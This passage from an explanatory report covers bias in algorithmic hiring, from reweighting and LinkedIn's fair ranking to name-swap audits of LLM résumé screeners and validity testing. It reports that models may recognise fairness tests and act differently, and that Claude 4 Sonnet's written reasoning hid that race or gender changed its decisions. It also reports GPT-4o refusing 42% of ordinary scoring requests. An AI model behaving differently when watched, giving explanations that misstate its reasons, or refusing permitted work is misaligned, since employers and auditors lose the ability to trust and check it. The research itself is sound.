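| Men | Hired | 160 | 0.9 | 144 |
| Men | Rejected | 640 | 1.025 | 656 |

The weighted hiring rate is 18% for both women (36 out of 200) and men (144 out of 800). The penalty on "women's" and the bonus for "executed" also disappear, because the weighted rate is 18% with or without either word.

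A developer who uses these weights assumes that the women and men in the pool were equally likely to deserve the job. That is true of the invented pool, where a fifth of each group deserved it, but it could be wrong for real applicants. If only the most determined women applied, they may have been better than the men, and equal rates would still undervalue them. If the women had less relevant experience, equal rates would lead the model to overestimate some of them. Liang, Hsieh and Lee point out that the existing method accounts only for the protected trait, and propose weights that also account for other features.

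Reweighting doesn't correct individual mistakes either. The 20 women the managers wrongly rejected are still labelled "rejected", while the 20 women they hired now count for almost twice as much. If the managers had hired only women who had worked for a certain rival, the reweighted model would favour that company's former staff even more strongly. Changing the labels could fix this, but only if someone could tell which 20 of the 180 rejected women deserved to be hired.

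### Reordering the ranking

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and reorder its results, as LinkedIn did in a system Geyik and colleagues described in 2019. When a recruiter entered a search, the software found everyone who matched and used the shares of women and men among them as targets for the ranking. A model then scored the candidates. The software sorted women and men into separate lists, best score first, and filled the ranking from these lists one position at a time, starting at the top.

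At each position, the software multiplies each group's target by the position number. Rounding the result down gives the minimum number of people from that group who should have appeared by then, and rounding it up gives the maximum. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the software gives the place to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

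For example, if 25% of the matching candidates are women, the minimum and maximum at position four are both one woman (0.25 × 4), so the top four include exactly one woman, as does each later set of four. If the best-scoring woman was sixth on score alone, she moves up to fourth, and the two men she passes each drop a place. The place still goes to the highest-scoring woman, so if the model underrates graduates of a women's college, they will still rank below other women. The method can also miss a minimum when there are four or more groups, such as combinations of sex and age, though Geyik and colleagues describe another method that always meets the minimums.

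In a three-week test in 2018, LinkedIn showed the reordered results to a random half of its recruiter tool's users. Results were representative in 95% of searches, compared with 33% under the old ranking. Within the top 100 candidates, the worse-represented gender typically had about 99% of its target share instead of about 77%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, so LinkedIn adopted the system for everyone. Geyik and colleagues did not report whether employers hired more women.

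Behzad and colleagues later audited the rankings from outside. They ran searches from New York between December 2024 and May 2025 on a cheaper version of the tool and inferred gender mainly from first names. In nearly every search for a specific position, women had less than their share of the first page of 25 candidates, though the gap had almost disappeared by the third or fourth page. Some imbalance is unavoidable near the top, since three places can't be 25% women, but women remained under-represented after the researchers allowed for this. Women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 or top 50 when the researchers repeated a search on later days.

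The most precise part of the audit covered only 12 searches, and outsiders can't tell whether LinkedIn still uses the 2019 method. But an imbalance does most harm on the first page, because recruiters start at the top. One interviewee in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) expected to get distracted around the twentieth CV.

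### Who counts as qualified

LinkedIn's system counted anyone who matched the recruiter's search as a qualified candidate. Suppose a recruiter looking for an engineer asks for a particular programming language and five years of work without a break. There are 1,000 matches, 150 of them women, so the target is 15%, or three women in the first 20. If the recruiter drops the rule about breaks, there are 1,600 matches, 400 of them women, and the target rises to 25%, or five women in the first 20. A ranking that met either target would count as perfectly representative. An employer could instead set a third target, based on women's share of everyone in the database, whatever their skills.

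Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people connected with the Danish portal, including recruiters, other staff, job seekers and employers. Almost all put qualifications first, but they disagreed about what counted as a qualification. One person in sales included personality traits, and another included cultural fit, which could give an employer a reason to turn away anyone unlike the current team. Several interviewees wanted the shortlist to match the makeup of the qualified pool. If five of 25 qualified candidates were women, for example, one in five of the people contacted would be a woman. Only one interviewee fully supported equal quotas.

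Reordering software can't determine whether a requirement is necessary. A recruiter who knows that managers routinely disregard career breaks can remove a rule against them before searching. If the rule stays, the software will reproduce its effect on every page of results.

### Showing people a balanced list

Recruiters still choose from the list, and they may have their own preferences. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, wrote eight similar profiles for each of 14 occupations and randomly gave each profile a man's or a woman's name, with matching pronouns. They recruited more than 4,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw eight candidates and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. The lists were a quarter, half or three-quarters women.

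Peng and colleagues found no significant gender preference in ten of the 14 occupations when the lists were half women and half men. Women received 50% of the recommendations for plumbers, although they hold only 3.5% of plumbing jobs, and 53% for software engineers. Preferences persisted in the other four occupations, where women received 60% of the recommendations for obstetrician-gynaecologists, 58% for nannies, 47% for urologists and 45% for dermatologists. For obstetrician-gynaecologists, 16 out of 100 participants chose four women, when chance would produce one or two. Changing the proportion of women on the list did not fully remove the bias for obstetrician-gynaecologists or nannies.

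Where balance worked, it worked by giving people more women to choose from, and there is no sign that it changed anyone's attitudes. For plumbers, software engineers and five other occupations, the share of women recommended also matched their share of the list when they made up a quarter or three-quarters of it. An employer whose recruiters behave this way will hire more women if it lists more women, but it can't fill half a plumbing shortlist with women if hardly any apply. In several occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out in the average, but an applicant whose CV goes to just one recruiter could still be affected by that recruiter's preference.

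These participants were not professional recruiters, and recommending a doctor to a friend is different from hiring one for a hospital. Someone who guesses that a friend would prefer a female gynaecologist may well be right.

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested LinkedIn's reordering method with 1,079 people from the same website. Participants chose four of ten candidates for each of three jobs, using profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelance help. Three of the ten were women, most of them near the bottom of TaskRabbit's ranking. Some participants saw that ranking, some saw a random order, and others saw the order produced by LinkedIn's method. The table shows how often their first choice was a woman.

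| Job | TaskRabbit's ranking | Random order | LinkedIn's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

LinkedIn's method helped women in all three jobs, but a random order achieved at least half the gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing a ranking that put women near the bottom. The method made less difference to the full set of four choices. For moving assistance, women's share of those choices rose from 23.3% to 28.5%. The effect was also weaker where the men's profiles showed many more completed tasks than the women's.

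### Interviewing people in order to learn

An employer that has interviewed few women can't judge its tool's scores for them very well, and reordering the list doesn't change that. The employer could use some interviews to find out more. *Hiring as Exploration*, by the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, tests an algorithm that does this by taking into account how good candidates might turn out to be, as well as how good they seem on current evidence.

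In a simplified example, managers have hired 80 of 400 interviewees with a common background and one of ten graduates of a women's college. The hiring rates are 20% and 10%, but ten people are too few to judge a college by. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus of two standard errors to each group's rate. A standard error measures how far chance is likely to have moved an estimate. The bonus is four percentage points for the first group and 19 for the graduates, so the graduates rank higher, with a score of 29% against 24%. If the employer interviews 90 more graduates and managers hire nine of them, the estimate is still 10%, but the bonus shrinks to six points and the graduates' score drops to 16%. If managers had hired more of them, the graduates could have stayed near the top because of their hiring rate.

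*Hiring as Exploration* uses data on applicants for professional services jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Its exploring algorithm selected interviewees who were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those selected under the company's existing practice. Ordinary supervised learning also raised the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. In simulations where applicants' hiring potential changed over time, the exploring algorithms were better at learning about those changes.

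To get this information, the employer has to interview applicants, including some with low estimates. If biased managers keep rejecting half of the women who deserve the job, more interviews will only narrow the algorithm's estimate around the wrong rate.

### Whether adjusting by group is fair

Reweighting uses people's sex during training, but the finished model can score an applicant without that information. LinkedIn's reordering uses each ranked candidate's sex. The objection is hardest to avoid there, since the man who drops from fourth to fifth drops because of his sex.

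*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) discusses a search that returns 80 men and 20 women when 20% of all qualified people are women. The paper argues that raising the women's share above 20% would require treating candidates differently because of their sex, and so would conflict with equal treatment. But leaving it at 20% would not address barriers that kept women from qualifying, or requirements that exclude women who could do the job.

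LinkedIn separated the two aims. Its models should give equally qualified people similar scores, while changes elsewhere in the product should address unequal outcomes. For example, LinkedIn could tell recruiters that women are under-represented in their results, suggest a broader search, or reorder each page to match the qualified pool. If a model's predictions treat groups unequally, LinkedIn's engineers are supposed to look for the cause, then for a remedy that doesn't use demographic data, and to use such data only as a last resort. Behzad and colleagues never saw the notices to recruiters in their searches.

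Supporters of adjustment can reply that the scores themselves may be unfair. LinkedIn tests for equal treatment using predictive parity, which means that among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group. A model that scored every man in the invented pool at 20% and every woman at 10% would pass this test, even though the two groups were equally deserving. Leaving the scores alone would preserve the managers' discrimination, while moving women up would bring the ranking closer to merit. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that their approach may only maintain the status quo, but call this a conscious choice to keep the algorithms from compounding the bias already in society.

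The reply is strong when the scores are wrong. If they reflect a real difference in ability to do the job, moving women up puts some weaker candidates above stronger ones, whether or not the law allows it. An employer can't tell which is true from hiring records alone. Without better evidence, it can still drop requirements that the job doesn't need. That may raise women's share of the qualified pool, and it applies the same rule to every applicant.

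## What tests of language models as resume screeners have found

An employer using an LLM screener usually has no training records to reweight, so the evidence of bias comes from tests. Researchers mostly use the name-swap test from the human experiments, but send the applications to a model instead of employers. Some tests found that models favour men, as Amazon's tool did, but more found that they favour women, and the newest found little or no gap.

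### How the test works

Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name, both from the lists used in the human experiments. Each model received one profile at a time, with only the advert's employer, job title, location and date, and gave a yes-or-no decision on whether to offer the candidate a phone screen.

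GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. Those pairs add equally to each group's total, so any gap comes from the other 1,396. The model approved only the white-named candidate in 953 of these and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, the 1,396 mismatched pairs should split roughly in half, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

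χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts, 953 and 443, and the result is about 186. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is not a plausible explanation for GPT-3.5's gap.

Names can affect individual answers even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model, had 2,803 mismatched pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5, but they split almost evenly: 1,382 favoured the white name and 1,421 the Black name. Some of those mismatches are probably random. Gao and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero and treated each answer as fixed. But *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used the same setting and found that identical prompts received different scores about 17% of the time.

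Other researchers ask the model for a score instead of a yes or no, then average the differences within pairs. A score can reveal effects that a yes-or-no answer hides. If a name adds two points out of 100 and the pass mark is 70, the decision changes only for candidates who would otherwise have scored 68 or 69.

Tests have to put both groups' names on the same applications. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that one of its own checks failed to do this. With reworded instructions, models seemed to rate Black-named applicants lower because a scheduling error had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications had averaged 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for the ones given white names. The gap disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications.

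### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models. For gender, they used twice as many pairs, 48,048 per model, and reported results for thirteen models. The table shows which group each model favoured and by how many percentage points. "None" means the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
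| Claude 3 Haiku | None | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Black, 0.37 | None |
| GPT-oss-120b | None | Women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Black, 0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
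| GPT-5.4-mini | None | None |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

The three smallest gaps, for Gemini and Grok on race and Gemma on gender, could be due to chance, because they aren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The rest of the pattern is hard to dismiss, because every clear gap in a model newer than GPT-3.5 favours Black or female candidates.

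The racial gap in GPT-3.5's approvals is about the same size as the 2.1-percentage-point gap in contact rates that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. But those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5 approved 91% of the candidates it assessed. It therefore rejected roughly 8% of white-named candidates and 10% of Black-named ones. The gap is larger relative to these rejection rates than to the approval rates, which matters if the model is used to screen people out.

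Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to adjust their models' behaviour first overcorrected and later brought the models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit that account. Their gap favoured white names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and had disappeared by GPT-5.4-mini in 2026. But the newer GLM-5.1 still favoured Black names by 1.60 points. The test also didn't vary how developers trained the models, so it can't show what caused the change.

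The evidence that models have shifted from favouring men to favouring women includes only one older model, and in another study, models from that period favoured women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 120 real résumés. Across all of these models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés.

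Approval rates also differed between Gao and colleagues' two tests, and the difference is unexplained. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was supposed to be the same. Something other than the candidates' names seems to have changed between the two runs, though comparisons within pairs may still be sound.

### Whom to hire and what to pay

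Gerszberg and colleagues asked each model three separate questions about a candidate: how qualified the person was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. Women generally did better on the first two, but every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less pay than men on average. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries combined, but testing only hiring decisions would have missed it.

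Keita and colleagues also found that models estimated higher salaries for men. They turned each of 2,484 anonymised résumés into twelve versions, a man's and a woman's for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive wording, but kept the same past jobs, schooling and skills. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral each estimated a salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between racial groups were much less consistent from model to model.

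Those percentages combine the effects of the candidate's apparent gender and the résumé's wording. The male version had a man's name, title and pronouns, but it also used words such as "technical lead" where the female version had words such as "people manager". To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues made crossed versions of 300 of the résumés, putting a man's name above the female wording and a woman's name above the male wording. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so they used the other four models. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

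| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

GPT-4o-mini's figure of −0.41% is too small to distinguish from zero. For the other three models, the name, title and pronouns accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap. When the models acted as a senior HR expert, the name had a clear effect only for Llama, while the male-coded wording raised the estimate in all four.

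It's debatable how much of the wording effect counts as bias. "Technical lead" may describe a better-paid job than "people manager", and a recruiter might respond to it in the same way. But if people tend to describe women as supportive and equally capable men as leaders, a screener that rewards the second description will lead to lower pay for women even if it ignores their names. Amazon's tool similarly favored the verb "executed", which was more common on men's resumes.

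Separating names from wording also helps explain why Keita and colleagues seem to contradict Gao and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points when deciding on phone screens, but gave the male version the higher salary. The salary gap disappeared once the wording was the same, so the two results for that model may not conflict. Wording doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek, which favoured women for phone screens but estimated higher salaries under men's names even when the wording was identical. One likely reason is that the two studies asked the model different questions, though the prompts and possibly the version of DeepSeek also differed.

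The same ranking can look more or less fair depending on the measure. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a program that ranks candidates by how closely their résumés match a job. Changes in candidates' scores and in who made the shortlist looked acceptable, but how far candidates moved in the ranking was borderline.

### Adding a real employer

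Most of these tests use short prompts, while an employer's prompt might also describe the company and specify how selective to be. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such details matter. They used IT résumés and told every model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial and gender gaps were close to zero.

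The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points when given Meta's details. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 also developed gaps. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

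Karvonen and Marks found gaps of a similar size after removing phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, so those phrases don't seem to explain the result. They also had models reason briefly before answering, which eliminated the gap in the prompt with Meta's details. The gap came back when they told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. An employer could easily add such an instruction during a busy month without thinking of it as a change to the screener.

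A recruiter would not have detected the bias by reading the models' explanations. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either and contained ordinary comments about experience and skills.

These gaps are several times larger than those in Gao and colleagues' test, although models in both tests had to decide whether to take a candidate further. Both tests included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured Black candidates by 0.37 points with the short prompt and by at least 6 points with Meta's details. The résumés and other instructions also differed, so the company description can't account for the whole difference between the papers. Within their experiment, though, Karvonen and Marks kept the résumés and anti-bias instructions the same when they changed the context.

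Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, which real screeners normally have. A clear list of requirements might reduce a name's influence on the answer, but they didn't test that.

### Instructions to be fair

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore gender. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried this in Japan, where women hold about 11% of managerial positions. They had Claude convert 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one twelve male and twelve female first names with the same surname. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare.

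Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, equivalent to one extra point on about one résumé in six. The gap was clear in every model except Llama. It appeared for finance managers and doctors as well as secretaries and nurses, and women even scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. Telling the models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender only reduced the average gap to 0.137, a change that could be due to chance.

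Giving the model a fair-minded role has been no more reliable. Keita and colleagues prompted models to act as a senior HR expert with 10 to 25 years of experience who used standard frameworks and had training in fairness. Compared with the ordinary recruiter role, this narrowed the salary gap in some cases and widened it in others. When the models considered the whole profile, only GPT-3.5's gap changed clearly, falling by $321. Describing expertise in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for having an HR expert check the results.

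Removing names has a more dependable effect, at least on the response to names. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced them with a placeholder, the gap between the male and female versions of the résumés almost vanished. This was bound to happen, because the versions differed only in their names. Once those were replaced, the versions were identical and any remaining difference was noise. The placeholder also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of requests. An employer would want to find such refusals before screening real applicants, whose résumés could otherwise go unscored.

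Real résumés contain clues to race other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory. The open models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates. Suppressing the models' internal signals for race and gender greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason, though the colleges also differ in other ways.

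Karvonen and Marks found the patterns of internal activity that distinguish Black from white candidates and women from men, then set them to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This adjustment also reduced the gaps caused by names to below 2.5 points in every case. It requires access to the inside of the model, which employers don't have when they use a commercial model over the internet.

Results also differ on which clues matter most. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with differently worded job adverts and found that an explicit demographic label was the main cause of bias. For JEV, a program that picks from fixed options instead of writing text, names had more influence than stated ethnicity. A test that uses only one type of clue can therefore miss a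 reaction to another.

### The newest models, order and chance

Tests published since September 2026 cover newer models and mostly find smaller gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and the open models Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3 on hiring, lending and medical decisions. They planned 36 comparisons by race and gender, and none showed a clear gap after correction for the number of tests. In decisions to shortlist a candidate, the difference between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence for the short prompts they used, but they had only twelve hiring profiles and didn't add the kind of company details that produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

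Models in these tests might recognise that they are being tested for fairness and behave better than they would at work. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had answered earlier and asked what the requests were for. When four applications, identical except for the names, had appeared side by side, the models described the task as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They had also ranked all four equally every time. But they also tied the applications when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may simply reflect that the applications were otherwise identical. The models almost never described a request with a single profile as a fairness test, which makes this concern weaker for tests like Gao and colleagues', where the model sees one candidate at a time.

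Vohra and Ravikiran also had models rank four applications of varying quality. Being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to the largest effect of race or gender. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name bias in four other models, but those models favoured résumés that came later. When the stronger of two résumés came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time.

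An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically, or in the order they applied, could therefore give some of them an advantage unrelated to their ability. If women tend to apply later, the effect of order could also look like a preference for or against women. Running the model several times, with the list reshuffled each time, would reduce both problems.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured how much a model's shortlist changes when it scores the same CVs again. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 572 CVs seven times each, using the same seven criteria. For each job, the researchers averaged each candidate's seven scores to find the top five, then checked how many of those five were missing from the top five in each run. On average, 30% were missing for Luna and 18% for Sol. Ties at the cut-off explain part of this, but an applicant could still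 make the shortlist in one run and miss it in the next with the same CV.

Adding a name or a statement of gender, ethnicity or origin had no clear effect on either model's scores or rankings. These additions changed Sol's shortlist less than running the model again did. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the models are unbiased, because random variation can hide a small bias. JEV gave almost the same scores every time, so differences as small as a tenth of a point out of 100 were clear. The largest was 0.37 points. Luna's estimated differences were similar, but its scores varied about eight times as much between runs.

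Laya, another program that picks from fixed options, gave identical scores every time. But when Ul Haq and colleagues added a name, about a fifth of the candidates in its original top five dropped out, whether the name was a man's or a woman's. Comparing male names with female names would have missed most of this effect, because both changed the shortlist by about the same amount.

### What an employer can infer

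An employer can't infer from the Amazon case whether its own screener favours men or women. An employer that expects a bias against women might move women up the ranking, which would widen the gap if the model already favoured them. A preference for women is also unacceptable, because it is still different treatment by sex, but it needs a different remedy.

A published result is a useful warning, but it applies to one combination of model, prompt, résumés and output. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap in Gao and colleagues' phone-screen decisions, yet gave women higher scores in Hoffstedde and colleagues' Japanese test. An employer planning to use the model in Japan would learn little from the first result, and neither result gives direct evidence about salary estimates.

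An employer needs to test the screener as its staff will use it, with real job adverts, the full prompt and a request for the same kind of answer. HR practitioners can supply details an outside tester may not know, such as whether recruiters add "top 10% only" to the prompt when there are many applications. Running unchanged applications several times first would show how much the screener's answers vary by chance.

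A small test can miss a real gap. At GPT-3.5's rates, 200 pairs would produce about twelve mismatches, perhaps eight in favour of the white name and four in favour of the Black name. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time. An employer could use thousands of pairs, as Gao and colleagues did, because a model can process them far faster than a recruiter. Even if the test found no gap, it would not show whether a neutral rule, such as one against career breaks, rejects more women.

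The employer also has to repeat the test when the prompt or the model changes, including when a vendor replaces the model behind its product. An employer that tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 and switched to GPT-4o-mini the following year without retesting would have been guarding against a bias in favour of white men while using a model that favoured Black and female candidates.

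## Checking that the score measures the job

A screener could treat every group alike and still recommend people who can't do the work, much as Amazon's tool gave near-random recommendations. To find that fault, an employer has to know what the job requires and which employees do it well. The people who do the job, supervise it or recruit for it have most of this knowledge.

### Studying the job

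A job analysis is a systematic study of a job's tasks and what they require of the person doing them. For a payroll clerk's job, an analyst would watch clerks at work, interview them and their supervisors, and read the training material. Clerks can describe tasks that job descriptions leave out, such as chasing managers for late timesheets, while supervisors know which mistakes cause the most trouble. The analyst would then ask a larger group of clerks and supervisors to rate how often each task comes up and how much it matters.

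The analysis lists the job's tasks and the knowledge, skills and abilities each one requires. It should separate what a clerk needs on her first day from what she can learn later. If new clerks can learn the company's payroll software in a week, an employer that demands experience with it will turn away capable people for little benefit.

The employer can then compare each résumé feature with the lists. Two years of reconciling invoices is relevant, because a clerk has to spot figures that don't match. The verb "executed" corresponds to nothing on either list. A career break might matter if tax rules changed while the applicant was away, but the employer could test her knowledge of the current rules instead of penalising the break.

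The people consulted can also mislead the analyst. If every clerk in the department has an accounting degree, they may say the job needs one. The analyst can ask which task a clerk without a degree would get wrong, and leave the degree off the list if nobody can name such a task.

Software can do part of this work. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025), a review of research on machine learning in hiring, cites several studies that inferred requirements from job descriptions and similar text. That saves time, but descriptions go out of date, and a model can't detect from the text that managers have ignored a listed requirement for years.

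### Choosing the label

An employer that trains its own model must also choose what the model will predict. Suppose a company has employed payroll clerks from three backgrounds and looks at four outcomes. One of these, the hiring rate, covers all applicants, and the other three cover only those hired.

| Background | Hired | Stayed two years | Rated highly by a manager | Errors per 1,000 payslips |
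|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting graduates | 40% | 35% | 50% | 6 |
| Former bank clerks | 25% | 55% | 65% | 5 |
| People returning from a career break | 10% | 75% | 45% | 3 |

A model trained to predict who got the job would score graduates highest. If it were trained instead to predict who stayed two years, it would favour people returning from a career break, and if it were trained to predict who was rated highly, it would favour former bank clerks.

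The label "was hired" records managers' preferences, and managers here favour people with degrees. "Stayed two years" depends partly on how the company treats its staff. If parents leave a branch because it refuses flexible hours, the model will give lower scores to applicants who resemble them, even though the branch caused the problem. A clerk who does the job badly but stays because they can't find other work also counts as a success.

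Ratings depend on what managers notice. Perhaps the returners mostly work from home, and their managers overlook work they don't see. Counting errors avoids that problem but may introduce another, because graduates may handle the payrolls with the most overtime and bonuses, where mistakes are easier to make. An HR practitioner who knows how the department divides its work could point this out to a developer, who couldn't tell from the table alone.

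Every available label may be flawed. The employer can pick the outcome closest to the tasks in the job analysis, allow for the difficulty of each payroll, and check whether a different label would change the ranking much. It can also use more than one outcome. Campion cites a study of warehouse workers that predicted turnover and performance together, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give errors relative to resignations.

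### Evidence that a score is valid

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score to judge who can do the job. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the field's US professional body, publishes the main professional guidance, *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The American Psychological Association approved the current fifth edition as an official statement in 2018.

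SIOP added guidance on AI-based assessments in 2023. According to Codility's *How we hold ourselves to the SIOP standard for AI-based assessment* (2026), that guidance is still the reference point, and a guide for HR practitioners extended it in April 2026. The 2023 guidance calls for scores that accurately predict later job performance or another relevant outcome. The new guide adds that validation samples should reflect real job contexts, so a study of students playing a game for course credit would provide little evidence about payroll clerks. Codility sells assessments and rates its own against the standard, so its account is a convenient summary of the guidance but weak evidence about its products.

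Content evidence comes from comparing what a tool scores with what the job requires. For example, an employer could give applicants a payroll with ten planted mistakes and count how many each one finds. The link to the work is easy to see if the job analysis was sound. Campion points out that machine learning can score open-ended written and spoken answers, which makes simulations like this more practical when there are many applicants.

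Employers can also check whether a score reflects the trait it is meant to measure. If a vendor claims that a game measures attention to detail, its scores should rise with scores on established tests of attention, and should not depend much on how often someone plays video games. The employer still needs a reason to think that attention to detail matters in payroll work. Campion found that software can produce personality estimates that agree with people's own answers to personality tests, but nobody had yet shown that the estimates predict job performance. The answers themselves have predicted it only weakly.

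The CHRO Association's *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors*, a guide for HR staff, is similarly cautious about games. It finds too little evidence that they consistently work better than traditional assessments, and advises employers to evaluate any game for the jobs they are filling.

### The validity coefficient

The most direct evidence comes from comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job. The usual measure is the validity coefficient, the correlation between the two. It is 1 if performance rises with the score in a perfect straight line, 0 if there is no straight-line relationship, and negative if higher scorers tend to do worse.

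Suppose an employer scores eight applicants for payroll jobs, hires all of them, and rates their performance out of ten a year later.

| Clerk | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Performance | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The formula for the correlation is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a clerk's score, y is her performance, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, both 4.5. The top line multiplies each clerk's distance from the average score by her distance from the average performance, then adds up the products, which gives 20. The squared distances add up to 42 for the scores and 18 for performance, so r is 20 / √(42 × 18), or about 0.73.

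Real tools do much worse than this. Campion gives about 0.20 as typical for mental ability tests before statistical corrections and 0.40 after them, and reports similar figures for machine-learning tools. Even such modest coefficients can be useful. If half of all applicants would do the job well and the employer hires the top fifth by score, about 61% of the people it hires would do well with a coefficient of 0.20 and 72% with 0.40, compared with 50% if it hired by lottery. These estimates assume that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

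A coefficient from a small group is very uncertain. With 40 clerks, a result of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.5. An employer that hires ten payroll clerks a year can't learn much this way, and will have to rely more on content evidence or on studies of similar jobs elsewhere.

### Missing results for rejected applicants

Employers rarely hire every applicant, so they usually have performance records only for the people they hired. If the employer in the example had hired only the four top scorers, E to H, the correlation between their scores and their performance would be zero. The tool would look useless, even though the four people it ruled out performed worse on average.

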